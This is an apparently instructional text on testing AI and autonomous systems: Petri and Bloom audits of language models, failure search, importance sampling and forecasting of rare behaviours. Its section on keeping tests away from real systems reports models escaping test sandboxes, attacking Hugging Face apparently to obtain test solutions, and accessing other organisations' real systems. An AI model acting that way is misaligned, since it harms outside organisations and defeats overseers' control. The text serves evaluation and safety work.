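The auditor can also rewind. If the model under test refuses a request, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach, and the model has no record of the refusal. This makes Petri good at falsification but complicates any estimate of frequency. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each attempt, and the auditor makes m independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is

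1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If a model fails in 5% of attempts (p = 5%) and the auditor makes 10 independent attempts (m = 10), the search will find at least one failure 40% of the time. An auditor that learns from each refusal would raise that figure.

For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and five as judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores per model under test. The tested models sometimes engaged in *whistleblowing*, which means reporting wrongdoing by their own organisation to outsiders, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suspects that the models were responding partly to the narrative pattern of the scenario. That is useful to know about the models, but it also means that an invented scenario written like a thriller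 may produce behaviour that an ordinary office archive would not.

The auditor can cause the failure it is looking for. Early versions of Petri pressured models until they complied, or asked leading questions such as whether any authorities ought to know. If a model then contacted the authorities, the test didn't show what it would have done unprompted. Anthropic changed the auditor's instructions to reduce this problem, but calls the balance imperfect. Reviewers assessing a reported failure therefore need to read the auditor's messages as closely as the model's.

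Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January, along with measures to keep models from recognising that they are being tested. In May, Anthropic released version 3.0 and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops AI tests, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). According to Meridian Labs' changelog, which runs to version 3.0.9, a judge's refusal to score a transcript no longer stops the run in the version 3 series, but leaves that transcript without a score. Testers should read the unscored transcripts themselves, because these may well be the most extreme, and leaving them out would make the model look better.

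Version 3 also works with Bloom and has an add-on for coding agents. Normally the auditor writes the instructions and invents the tools for the model under test. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* instead describes tests in which the model runs inside software that programmers actually use, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with its real instructions and tool list. When the model calls a tool, the auditor intercepts the call and usually invents the result. For example, it may report that a folder has been deleted when nothing has changed. Using the real software removes one difference from real use, but the invented results still have to be consistent. If the auditor lists a file and later reports that it doesn't exist, the agent's confused reaction is weak evidence of how it would behave on a real computer.

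### What the rate refers to

It is tempting to read an elicitation rate of 40% for delusional sycophancy as "the model does this 40% of the time". The rate refers only to the scenarios in the set. Suppose the scenarios fall into types, and the model fails with probability pₛ on type s. If wₛ is that type's share of the test and vₛ its share of real conversations, then

rate in the test = Σ wₛ pₛ

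rate in real use = Σ vₛ pₛ

A test for delusional sycophancy simulates only deluded users. If one real user in 2,000 were deluded, and the model failed with 40% of them, the failure rate in real use would be 0.02%, which is still 2,000 failures a day for a service with ten million daily conversations. Most test reports can't include this calculation because nobody has measured the shares vₛ.

The 40% may not apply to real deluded users either. Bloom's scenarios are designed to bring out the behaviour, and its simulated user keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns. Real users may be less persistent, or more persistent over weeks of conversation. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal such a difference, because Bloom's error bars only show how much the rate varies between sets of scenarios generated in the same way. They can be narrow even if all the sets differ from real use in the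 same respect.

Anthropic advises users of Petri to rely on comparisons between models, since absolute scores are rarely useful. Comparisons are safer, but they can also go wrong, as this invented example shows:

| | Share of test | Share of real use | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fantasies | 80% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Delusions about medicine | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
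| **Rate in the test** | | | **18%** | **28%** |
| **Rate in real use** | | | **42%** | **22%** |

Model A looks better in the test even though Model B is better for users. A developer can guard against this by reporting the failure rate for each type of scenario separately. If one model has the lower rate on every type, it will also have the lower rate on any mixture of them.

### Keeping a test away from real systems

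An agent can't do any damage in τ-bench, where a refund changes only an invented database, or in Petri, where a dangerous command gets only an invented reply. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that simulated tools can't reveal behaviour that depends on real consequences. To test whether a model can break into computers, testers normally give it working computers on a working network, which they must isolate from other systems.

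This separation failed repeatedly in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the solutions to the test (summarised in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and, on July 30, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a Claude model reached the internet while working in or with another company's test environment, then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of a different organisation.

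PBS reported that the models were given a fictional scenario and told to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The test therefore rewarded a successful break-in. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) adds that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and that Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments. A failure check that looks only at whether the model completed its task can't detect whether the victim was real.

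Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who did 10,000 runs would have about a 65% chance of seeing no escape. Even thousands of runs without an escape are therefore poor evidence that the isolation works. Testers can check the isolation directly by trying to reach outside systems from within the environment before a model has access to it, and again after every configuration change.

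Testers also need to notice an escape promptly. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic didn't start its review until July 23, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day, had found all three incidents by the next, and notified the organisations on July 27. The transcripts had contained the evidence for months. An alarm on outgoing network traffic, with an automatic stop, could have prompted a review on the first day.

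Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't isolate it, and if the statement is false, it gives the model a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. Testers can instead list the machines that the model may attack and tell it to stop if it encounters any others. Mexico Business News reported that the three Claude models reacted differently once there were signs that the systems were real, so these instructions are only a second line of defence behind a network block that has to hold even when the model carries on.

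## Searching the task space for failures

A search algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next case. Testers prepare covering arrays, rendered pictures and Bloom's scenarios before they see any results, however, so a near miss in one test doesn't affect the choice of the next.

A small example shows how much this can save. Suppose two independent disturbances act on a drone, a gust of wind x₁ and an error in its altitude reading x₂. Both follow the standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), and the drone crashes when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 6. The sum has a standard deviation of √2, so with Z for a standard normal variable,

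P_fail = P(x₁ + x₂ > 6) = P(Z > 6/√2) ≈ 0.000011

A tester who draws cases at random needs about 90,000 runs per crash, or two months at a minute per run.

The most likely failure here is (3, 3). The probability density p(x) is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2), so it falls with distance from (0, 0), and (3, 3) is the closest point at which the sum reaches 6. A gust of 6 with no altitude error also crashes the drone, but its density is e⁹, or about 8,100, times lower, so a crash is far more likely to come from two fairly large disturbances than from a single enormous one.

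### Following the safety margin

The drone's safety margin is 6 − x₁ − x₂, which serves the same purpose as the margins calculated from temporal logic. A simple search starts at (0, 0) and repeatedly takes a random step of length 0.5, keeping the step only if the margin shrinks. About half of all steps shrink the margin, by 0.45 on average, so the search reaches a crash in fewer than 30 runs.

That crash could be anywhere along the line x₁ + x₂ = 6. To find the most likely one, Corso and colleagues describe an objective to minimize, which equals the margin for a safe run and −p(x) for a failure. Once the search has found a crash, it can lower the objective only by moving to more likely crashes, which leads it along the line towards (3, 3).

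The method needs a margin that changes gradually. If the only results were "crash" and "no crash", the search would be no better than random. The search can also get stuck. Suppose a tester varies when a pedestrian steps into the road. Stepping out slightly earlier may bring the car within two metres, and earlier still may let the pedestrian cross safely, while a collision happens only at a very different time. A search that accepts only improvements would stop at two metres and never reach the collision.

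Simulated annealing avoids some of these traps by sometimes accepting a case that raises the objective it is minimizing, with probability exp(−β · increase). At β = 1, it accepts an increase of 0.5 about 61% of the time, and at β = 5 about 8%. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of cases and combine them. For example, the drone survives (5, 0) and (0, 4), but taking x₁ from the first and x₂ from the second gives (5, 4), where it crashes.

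*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) concentrates the search around near misses. Its tool identifies them by predicting where a simulated car could be moments later, then tries small variations of each. It found 128.7% more failures than a random approach and 38.1% more than an existing failure predictor. The random approach found about 44 failures for every 100 the tool found, so failures must have been fairly common in these scenarios. Feedback helps much more when failures are as rare as the drone's crashes.

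If a single simulation takes hours, even 30 runs may be too many. *Bayesian optimisation* reduces the number by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the margins measured so far. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) uses it to look for the environment settings with the smallest margin. The procedure has four steps:

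1. Run a few cases and record their margins.
2. Fit the model, which gives every untried case a predicted margin μ and an uncertainty σ.
3. Choose the next case by a rule such as "lowest μ − 2σ".
4. Run it, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Suppose the model predicts a margin of 1.0 ± 0.2 for one case and 2.5 ± 1.5 for another. The rule gives 0.6 and −0.5, so the tester runs the second case, which is more likely to fail despite its larger predicted margin. In the drone example, the margin is 6 at (0, 0) and 5 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which already suggests raising both disturbances.

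Gaussian processes scale poorly with the number of variables and the number of runs. If the gust can change at each of 50 moments, x₁ becomes 50 variables. Other optimisers that choose all of a run's disturbances at once also work poorly on long runs, because the number of possible runs grows exponentially with run length.

### Choosing disturbances one step at a time

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, choose the disturbances during the run. They treat the search as a decision problem for an *adversary*, a program that learns by trial and error to make the system under test fail. The *state* is the current situation in the simulator, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft. The *action* is the next disturbance. The *reward* depends on how far the run has got:

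- at each step before the end, log p(x | s), the logarithm of how likely disturbance x is in state s
- at the end, a fixed bonus R_E if the run is a failure
- at the end, −d if it is not, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among failing runs the most likely one earns the highest total. The bonus still has to be large enough. In the drone example, let the adversary choose x₁ and then x₂, and use the margin as the miss distance. Leaving out a constant that is the same in every row, the totals are:

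| x₁, x₂ | Log-likelihood | Outcome | Total if R_E = 0 | Total if R_E = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | misses by 6 | −6 | −6 |
| 1, 1 | −1 | misses by 4 | −5 | −5 |
| 3, 3 | −9 | crash | −9 | 11 |
| 6, 0 | −18 | crash | −18 | 2 |

Without a bonus, the adversary would learn to choose (1, 1), which is safe. Any bonus above 4 makes (3, 3) the best choice.

Deciding step by step also allows the adversary to reuse good beginnings. After a gust of 3, it needs an altitude error of only 3, but after a gust of −1 it would need one of 7, so few further runs should start that way. Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which stores the beginnings it has tried as a branching tree. At each point it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

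Q + c · √(ln N / n)

Q is the estimated total reward after choosing that disturbance, N is the number of visits to that point in the tree, and n is the number of times the search has chosen the disturbance there. The second term favours disturbances that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly.

They applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions and tells them to climb, descend or hold their altitude. The software came in compiled form, which hid its internal state, so the adversary picked a seed for the simulator's random number generator at every step. Replaying the same seeds reproduced the same flight. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) says the adversary also used seeds because the simulator's sensor, aircraft and pilot models were too complicated to control directly.

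Lee and colleagues counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They searched 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found a near collision in 18. With three aircraft, they found one in 25 of 100. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in two-aircraft encounters. The 18% is the search's success rate, not the risk of flying with ACAS X. In nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later prototype had near collisions in about 0.017%.

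The flights also showed how the failures happened. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude in the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb, so the pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below. In another, three aircraft sent each other conflicting messages, and all three pilots received the same instruction, which did nothing to separate them. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

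Adaptive stress testing needs a probability model of the disturbances. It also uses reinforcement learning, a type of trial-and-error training, which Corso and colleagues warn may take many runs and be difficult to get working. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the search had missed near collisions in the 82 two-aircraft situations where it found none, or whether there were none to find.

### Keeping a failure in every cell

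The methods above look for one best case, whereas *quality-diversity search* collects many good cases that differ from each other. Its best-known form is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. The tester picks a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm runs some random cases and puts each in its cell. It then repeatedly takes a stored case, changes it slightly, runs the new version and finds its cell. If the new version is better than the case already in that cell, the algorithm replaces the old case with the new one. For failure search, "better" can mean a smaller margin among safe cases and a higher likelihood among failures.

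With the drone's crashes divided by the strength of the gust, a perfect search would end with this:

| Gust (x₁) | Most likely crash in the cell | Likelihood relative to (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | (1, 5) | 2% |
| 1 to 2 | (2, 4) | 37% |
| 2 to 4 | (3, 3) | 100% |
| 4 to 5 | (4, 2) | 37% |
| above 5 | (5, 1) | 2% |

A developer can see from the table that the drone may crash even in a light wind, which the single answer (3, 3) would not reveal. The stored near misses are also useful, because a small change to one may produce a failure in a neighbouring cell.

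The tester has to choose the features beforehand and can use only a few, because each added feature multiplies the number of cells. Different cells may also contain the same failure mode. All five crashes in the table, for example, have the same cause, and a repair that made the drone withstand larger combined disturbances would prevent all of them.

### Letting a language model propose cases

A language model can vary test cases such as customer messages, which have no numeric parameters for a search algorithm to adjust. In the simplest version, the tester gives the model a description of the task and earlier cases with their results, then asks for new cases that are likely to cause failures. The tester runs these, adds the results to the prompt and asks again. Alternatively, developers can train the model that proposes cases, rewarding it each time the system under test fails.

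*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* describes a questioner trained to find weaknesses in vision-language models. Its questions started out simple and became more complex during training, and it began to probe some skills only after it had exploited the basic weaknesses. A search that stopped at the first failures would not have tested those skills.

This approach needs no margin, grid or simulator physics, but it relies completely on the failure check. It also stops finding new failures when the proposing model repeats familiar themes or has the same blind spots as the system under test. Testers rarely have a usable p(x) for conversations, so they can ask for realistic cases but can't calculate which failure is most likely.

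### When the search finds absurd failures

A common objection to all of these methods is that they find failures that will never happen. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem, as an oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane too late for anyone to avoid it. The usual reply is to penalise unlikely disturbances, but the penalty must have the right strength. Suppose the drone search minimises

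6 − x₁ − x₂ + λ · (x₁² + x₂²)/2

where the last term grows as the disturbances become less likely. The minimum is at x₁ = x₂ = 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the search returns (10, 10), a crash far more extreme than necessary. With λ = 1, it returns (1, 1), which is no crash at all. Only λ = 1/3 gives (3, 3), and a tester can't know that value beforehand. The two-part cost avoids this difficulty because it considers likelihood only once a case has failed.

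A penalty is also only as accurate as the probabilities it is based on. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, gave other cars a 1% chance per time step of a moderate slowdown and a 0.1% chance of a strong one, figures they chose themselves because they had no driving data. If the drone's altitude error had a standard deviation of 2, the most likely crash would be (1.2, 4.8), and crashes would be about 330 times as frequent. Assumed probabilities can also be too high. The ACAS X simulator left out the early warnings that pilots get about nearby traffic, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer in reality than in the simulator.

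Testers can also rule out unfair cases altogether. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, trained an adversary to drive a second car on a simulated two-lane highway and cause collisions with the car under test. A collision counted only if the adversary had kept a safe distance when it cut in or braked. For two cars in the same lane, with v_f for the speed of the following car and v_l for that of the leading car in metres per second, the safe distance in metres was

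(v_f² − v_l²)/10 + 0.2 · v_f + 5

The adversary earned 30 points for a valid collision and lost points for an invalid one. An earlier adversary that earned the same reward for any collision found fewer valid failures than both this one and a genetic algorithm that fixed the adversary's moves in advance. Humeniuk and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm to choose other starting positions and speeds from which to replay the successful moves. This found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone, with the same total budget.

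The rule is quite strict on the car under test. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), a collision counts as a valid failure with a gap of only 10 metres, because the formula allows the car just 0.2 seconds to react. Allowing one second would raise the distance to 30 metres, and some of the valid failures would then count as unfair. The experiment used a simple two-dimensional simulator and two small driving programs, so it provides evidence about the search method but doesn't show how cars on the road would perform.

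A search, like a covering array, can't find a failure that depends on a factor the tester left out. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that users generally don't consult crash records when they choose which factors the search may vary.

### The same failure many times over

After finding (3, 3), the drone search can easily produce (3.1, 3), (3, 3.1) and many other crashes that reveal nothing new. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes this as the main drawback of falsification, which tends to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one. In most of the tests in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), finding more than 50 failures took hardly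 more simulations than finding one, possibly because the others were close to the first.

Raw counts of failures can therefore mislead. Lee and colleagues also ran one search for flights in which ACAS X had a near collision but its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and another for the reverse. They found 28 flights in the first search and 39 in the second, which they report as 39% more for TCAS. But the 28 came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so TCAS had more than twice as many when counted by starting situation.

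One remedy is a *diversity reward*, a bonus for distance from the failures already found. Suppose the drone search maximises the log-likelihood of a crash plus twice its distance from the nearest crash already found. After finding the crash at (3, 3), the search would return one at about (4.4, 1.6) or (1.6, 4.4). With a larger bonus, it would return a more distant, less likely crash. Another remedy is to sample from all failures in proportion to their likelihood, as Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer did. About 95% of the drone's sampled crashes would then have a gust between 1.7 and 4.6.

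Testers can also group similar failures afterwards, which is called *clustering*. Humeniuk and colleagues first removed near-duplicates, then turned each collision into a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, brakes in the same lane, collision". They measured how different two collisions were by counting the events they needed to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. An algorithm then grouped collisions with similar sequences. This sorted about 200 distinct failures per driving program into about 12 groups, few enough for people to watch videos from each.

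The number of failure groups is an imperfect measure of how varied a model's failures are. *ProbeLLM*, a system that searches for errors in language models, found more groups in models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.864). *ProbeLLM* (2026) presents this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. However, part of the correlation could arise because the algorithm has more errors to group when a model fails more often.

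### Turning failures into a claim that can be tested

A group of similar failures helps with repair once someone can describe what they have in common and predict where the error will happen next. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automated this for AI agents that do tasks such as editing code and analysing spreadsheets. The study collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and agent software.

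For each failure, a language model describes what the agent did wrong, at what point, under what condition, and what it should have done. For example, an agent may calculate a total correctly but stop before saving the report. The system then builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the suspected condition but change the surroundings. If the original task was to analyse a table and save the result, a sibling may be to query a database and save the result in a different format. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a judge model checks whether it makes the same mistake. Wiles and colleagues applied the same principle when they generated new pictures to check a suspected cause.

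To group the failures, Huang and colleagues compared embeddings of the explanations and had a language model judge the borderline pairs. Linking similar pairs can put dissimilar failures in the same group, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C while A and C have little in common. In a test on 961 failures, such chains put 650 into one group. The researchers therefore split any group whose members were not clearly more similar to each other than to outsiders. A language model then wrote a description of each group, which had to fit every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it.

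This produced 536 descriptions. Two people who checked a sample accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. But the groups averaged only about two failures each, so many descriptions are closer to accounts of single incidents than to established failure modes.

The generated tasks also needed a lot of checking. In 1,451 attempts to build a task, automatic checks rejected 349 versions and a reviewing model rejected another 638. In 255 attempts, the failure check required something that the instructions didn't mention, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly could have been marked as failing.

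The sibling tests show how unreliable an explanation based on one failure can be. Of the 94 explanations that Huang and colleagues tested on at least three siblings, 48 recurred in none of them, 26 recurred in some but fewer than two thirds, and only 20 recurred in two thirds or more. A developer who had trained the agent to correct all 94 supposed weaknesses would have spent much of their effort on quirks of individual tasks.

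An explanation may still be right even if the mistake doesn't recur in sibling tasks. If an agent makes a mistake in one run out of ten, nine runs (three on each of three siblings) would all be free of it 39% of the time (0.9⁹). A developer should run many more siblings before dismissing an explanation for a rare but serious error.

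## Estimating how often a failure will occur

A search that concentrates on dangerous cases finds many failures, but the number depends on which cases it tests. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that detects runways for landing aircraft, and 571 of 999 simulated runs failed. The paper estimated the failure probability in operation at only 0.58%. At that rate, 999 runs drawn from the conditions expected in operation would include about six failures.

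To estimate a failure rate from test results, a tester has to know how likely each case is to occur in operation, p(x), and how likely the test was to include it. A search that always picks the case with the smallest predicted margin has no inclusion probabilities of this kind, so its failure count can't be converted into a rate afterwards.

### Plain sampling

The simplest estimator is plain *Monte Carlo* sampling. The tester draws N independent cases from p(x), runs them and takes the share that fail. Write P for the failure probability. Each run counts as 1 with probability P and as 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of P(1 − P). The average of N runs then has a standard error of

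√(P(1 − P)/N)

For rare failures, the standard error is about 1/√(NP) as a fraction of P. NP is the expected number of failures, so a standard error of 10% of P takes about 100 failures, however many runs that requires. The same formula gives the 96 deaths in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, since a 95% margin of error of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

The drone from the previous section, which crashes when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 6, has a failure probability of about 0.000011. Seeing 100 crashes would take about 9 million runs, or 17 years at a minute per run.

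### Sampling dangerous cases and weighting them

*Importance sampling* draws cases from another distribution q(x), in which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight that undoes the distortion. It relies on multiplying and dividing by q(x):

P = ∫ 1{x fails} · p(x) dx = ∫ 1{x fails} · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx

The second integral is an average over cases drawn from q, so the tester can estimate P by adding up the weights w(x) = p(x)/q(x) of the failing runs and dividing by the total number of runs.

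The most likely crash, which a search can find, is a good place to sample. For the drone it is (3, 3), so let q be a normal distribution centred there, again with standard deviation 1. The weight is

w = exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2) / exp(−((x₁ − 3)² + (x₂ − 3)²)/2) = exp(9 − 3(x₁ + x₂))

Here is the calculation for four invented runs:

| x₁, x₂ | Sum | Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4, 2.9 | 6.3 | crash | 0.0000502 |
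| 2.1, 3.0 | 5.1 | safe | 0 |
| 4.0, 3.5 | 7.5 | crash | 0.0000014 |
| 2.2, 3.1 | 5.3 | safe | 0 |

Half of the runs crashed, but the average contribution is 0.000013, close to the true rate. Four runs won't usually give an estimate this close. The variance of a single run's contribution is about 4.8 P², so the relative standard error after N runs is √(4.8/N). Reducing it to 10% takes 480 runs, which take eight hours instead of 17 years.

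The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to their probability. Every weight would then equal P, so a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing P, but practical methods try to approximate it.

### A precise estimate that is wrong

A sampling distribution can produce a higher share of failures and still give worse estimates. If the tester centred q on (6, 6), nearly every run would crash, but the typical estimate from 480 runs would be about 200 times too low. This is because nearly all of the drone's risk comes from sums just above 6, which this q hardly ever produces. The tester can get some warning from the weights, because a single run usually contributes most of the total.

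If q misses a whole failure mode, the tester may get no warning. Suppose the drone also crashes when a gust from the opposite direction exceeds 4 (x₁ < −4). This has a probability of 0.000032 and raises the true rate to 4.3 crashes per 100,000 runs. A tester who samples around (3, 3) would still get about 1.1, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 1.3. The weights would look fine, and repeating the test would give the same answer.

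The estimate is unbiased in theory because q gives every possible crash a probability above zero, the condition that Delecki and colleagues state. But fewer than one in 700 billion runs from this q would have a gust below −4. The tester could draw 100 of the runs from a much wider distribution, such as one centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 3. About nine of them would have a gust below −4 and reveal the second failure mode.

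Wide sampling and weighting both become less useful as the number of disturbances grows. Moving the centre of one disturbance by half a standard deviation gives an average squared weight of 1.28. If a run has 50 disturbances and the tester moves them all by this much, these averages multiply to about 270,000, and a few very large weights may dominate the result. Delecki and colleagues say the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions.

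### Letting the results adjust the sampling

Adaptive methods improve q as results come in. The *cross-entropy method* starts with cases from p(x), keeps the 10% that came closest to failing, and centres q on their weighted average. For the drone, the centre would move to about (1.2, 1.2), then to (2.3, 2.3), and reach the crashes in the third round.

For long runs, Delecki and colleagues train a neural network to choose the distribution of each disturbance from the current state of the simulation. In a test where a controller tried to keep a pendulum upright, the network learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, and so found falls to both sides. On four simulated systems, their method gave more accurate estimates than plain sampling and earlier importance sampling.

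The cross-entropy method needs a margin, whereas the runway detector either finds the runway or misses it. Moss and colleagues therefore fitted a Gaussian process that predicts the probability of failure for untried cases. A case consisted of the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, from which a flight simulator produced the picture. In each round, their method, *Bayesian safety validation*, ran three cases:

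- one where the prediction was most uncertain, with a preference for likely conditions
- one on the predicted boundary between success and failure
- one drawn from the predicted failures in proportion to their likelihood in operation

After 333 rounds, they applied the fitted model to a grid of 250,000 cases and calculated that the predicted failures accounted for 0.58% of the probability.

They also tried the three rules separately on an artificial problem with a known failure probability and two separate regions of failure. Each version had 90 runs:

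| Rule for choosing runs | Share of runs that failed | Error in estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain cases only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary cases only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

The rule that found the most failures gave a much worse estimate than the rule that found the fewest. Looking only at the boundary gave the worst estimate, because it tends to refine one failure region and ignore the other.

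With all three rules and 999 runs, the error was below 1% on each of three artificial problems. The estimate for the runway detector can't be checked this way because nobody knows the detector's true failure probability. The detector also had only two factors to vary, and a grid that fine would be impossible with ten. Moss and colleagues say that a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft is using the method to supplement its certification work.

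### Accelerated driving tests

Traffic has far more than two factors, since every nearby vehicle can act differently at every moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) kept most of the traffic normal but, at selected moments, used a trained program to make one of the surrounding vehicles more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

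The weight of a run is the product, over all moments, of

probability of the manoeuvre in normal traffic / probability of the manoeuvre in the test

Suppose a particular cut-in has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in normal traffic and 1 in 10 in the test. A crash that follows it then counts as a thousandth of a crash. Moments of normal driving contribute a factor of 1 to a run's weight, so even in a long run only a few factors can make the weight extreme.

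Training the program was difficult because almost nothing that happens in traffic leads to a crash. Feng and colleagues removed the non-critical moments from the training data and joined the rest, which is what "dense" refers to. In their basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway, and they could discard 99.78% of the time steps.

The car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated runs, about 20,000 times as often as in simulated normal traffic, where the rate was 0.0000158%. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test. Feng and colleagues wanted a 90% margin of 30%, for which the plain Monte Carlo formula requires

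(1.645/0.3)² / 0.000000158 ≈ 190 million runs

The accelerated test needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, it needed only about 940 times fewer.

Feng and colleagues reported a much larger reduction in testing for a real car that drove on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision, compared with 25 million and 21 million in normal traffic, a factor of roughly 160,000 to 180,000. The figures for normal traffic must be calculations, because nobody could have driven a real car through 25 million tests. The simulated result is better supported, because they ran 234 million tests in normal simulated traffic and compared the crash rates, crash types and impact speeds.

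They also got a confident underestimate of the crash rate when they trained the program on runs produced by its own latest version. They avoided this by generating the training runs with a fixed rule instead.

### From the riskiest test questions to rarer ones

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so even a single question can have a failure probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a certain behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. A query that gets a harmless answer once may still have a 0.1% elicitation probability for a harmful behaviour.

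Small probabilities of failure add up over many queries, as they do over repeated attempts by Petri's auditor. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, a million independent queries have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Measuring a small failure probability by repeated sampling takes many answers. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 answers has only a 5% chance of including even one failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling instead. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

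This covers only the queries that somebody tests, and a public service receives vastly more. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test to the riskiest in a larger set. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and rank the queries by score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line at the top of the ranking, so that the score exceeded by one query in n is

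ψ(n) = c + d · log n

Jones and colleagues fit c and d to the ten highest scores and extend the line. In this invented example, a tester has measured 1,000 queries, and the last two rows are forecasts:

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

They tested this on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures refer to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have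 been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell to a factor of about 16 to 29 when the forecasts used 1,000 queries.

Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is often tiny. The method did better on larger probabilities. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was a factor of 1.5. In another, Jones and colleagues varied a model's instructions and forecast how likely it was to choose answers such as seeking power on multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average.

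The forecast depends on two assumptions. The first is that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the line. Jones and colleagues checked this only for sets up to a thousand times as large as the test. They expect it to hold for billions of queries, but nobody has tested that. The second is that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. A developer could draw the test from past conversations, such as those Sheahan and Carroll replayed, but attackers change their methods when the old ones fail. If one user in a million discovers a new trick that always works, the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary queries contain no information about that trick.

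### What weighting can't correct

Similarly, weighting corrects for the tester's choice of q(x), but it can't correct a wrong p(x) or an inaccurate simulator. If the drone's altitude error were really twice as large as assumed, crashes would be about 330 times as frequent. Importance sampling with the wrong p(x) would still converge on 0.000011, and more runs would only make that wrong estimate look more certain.

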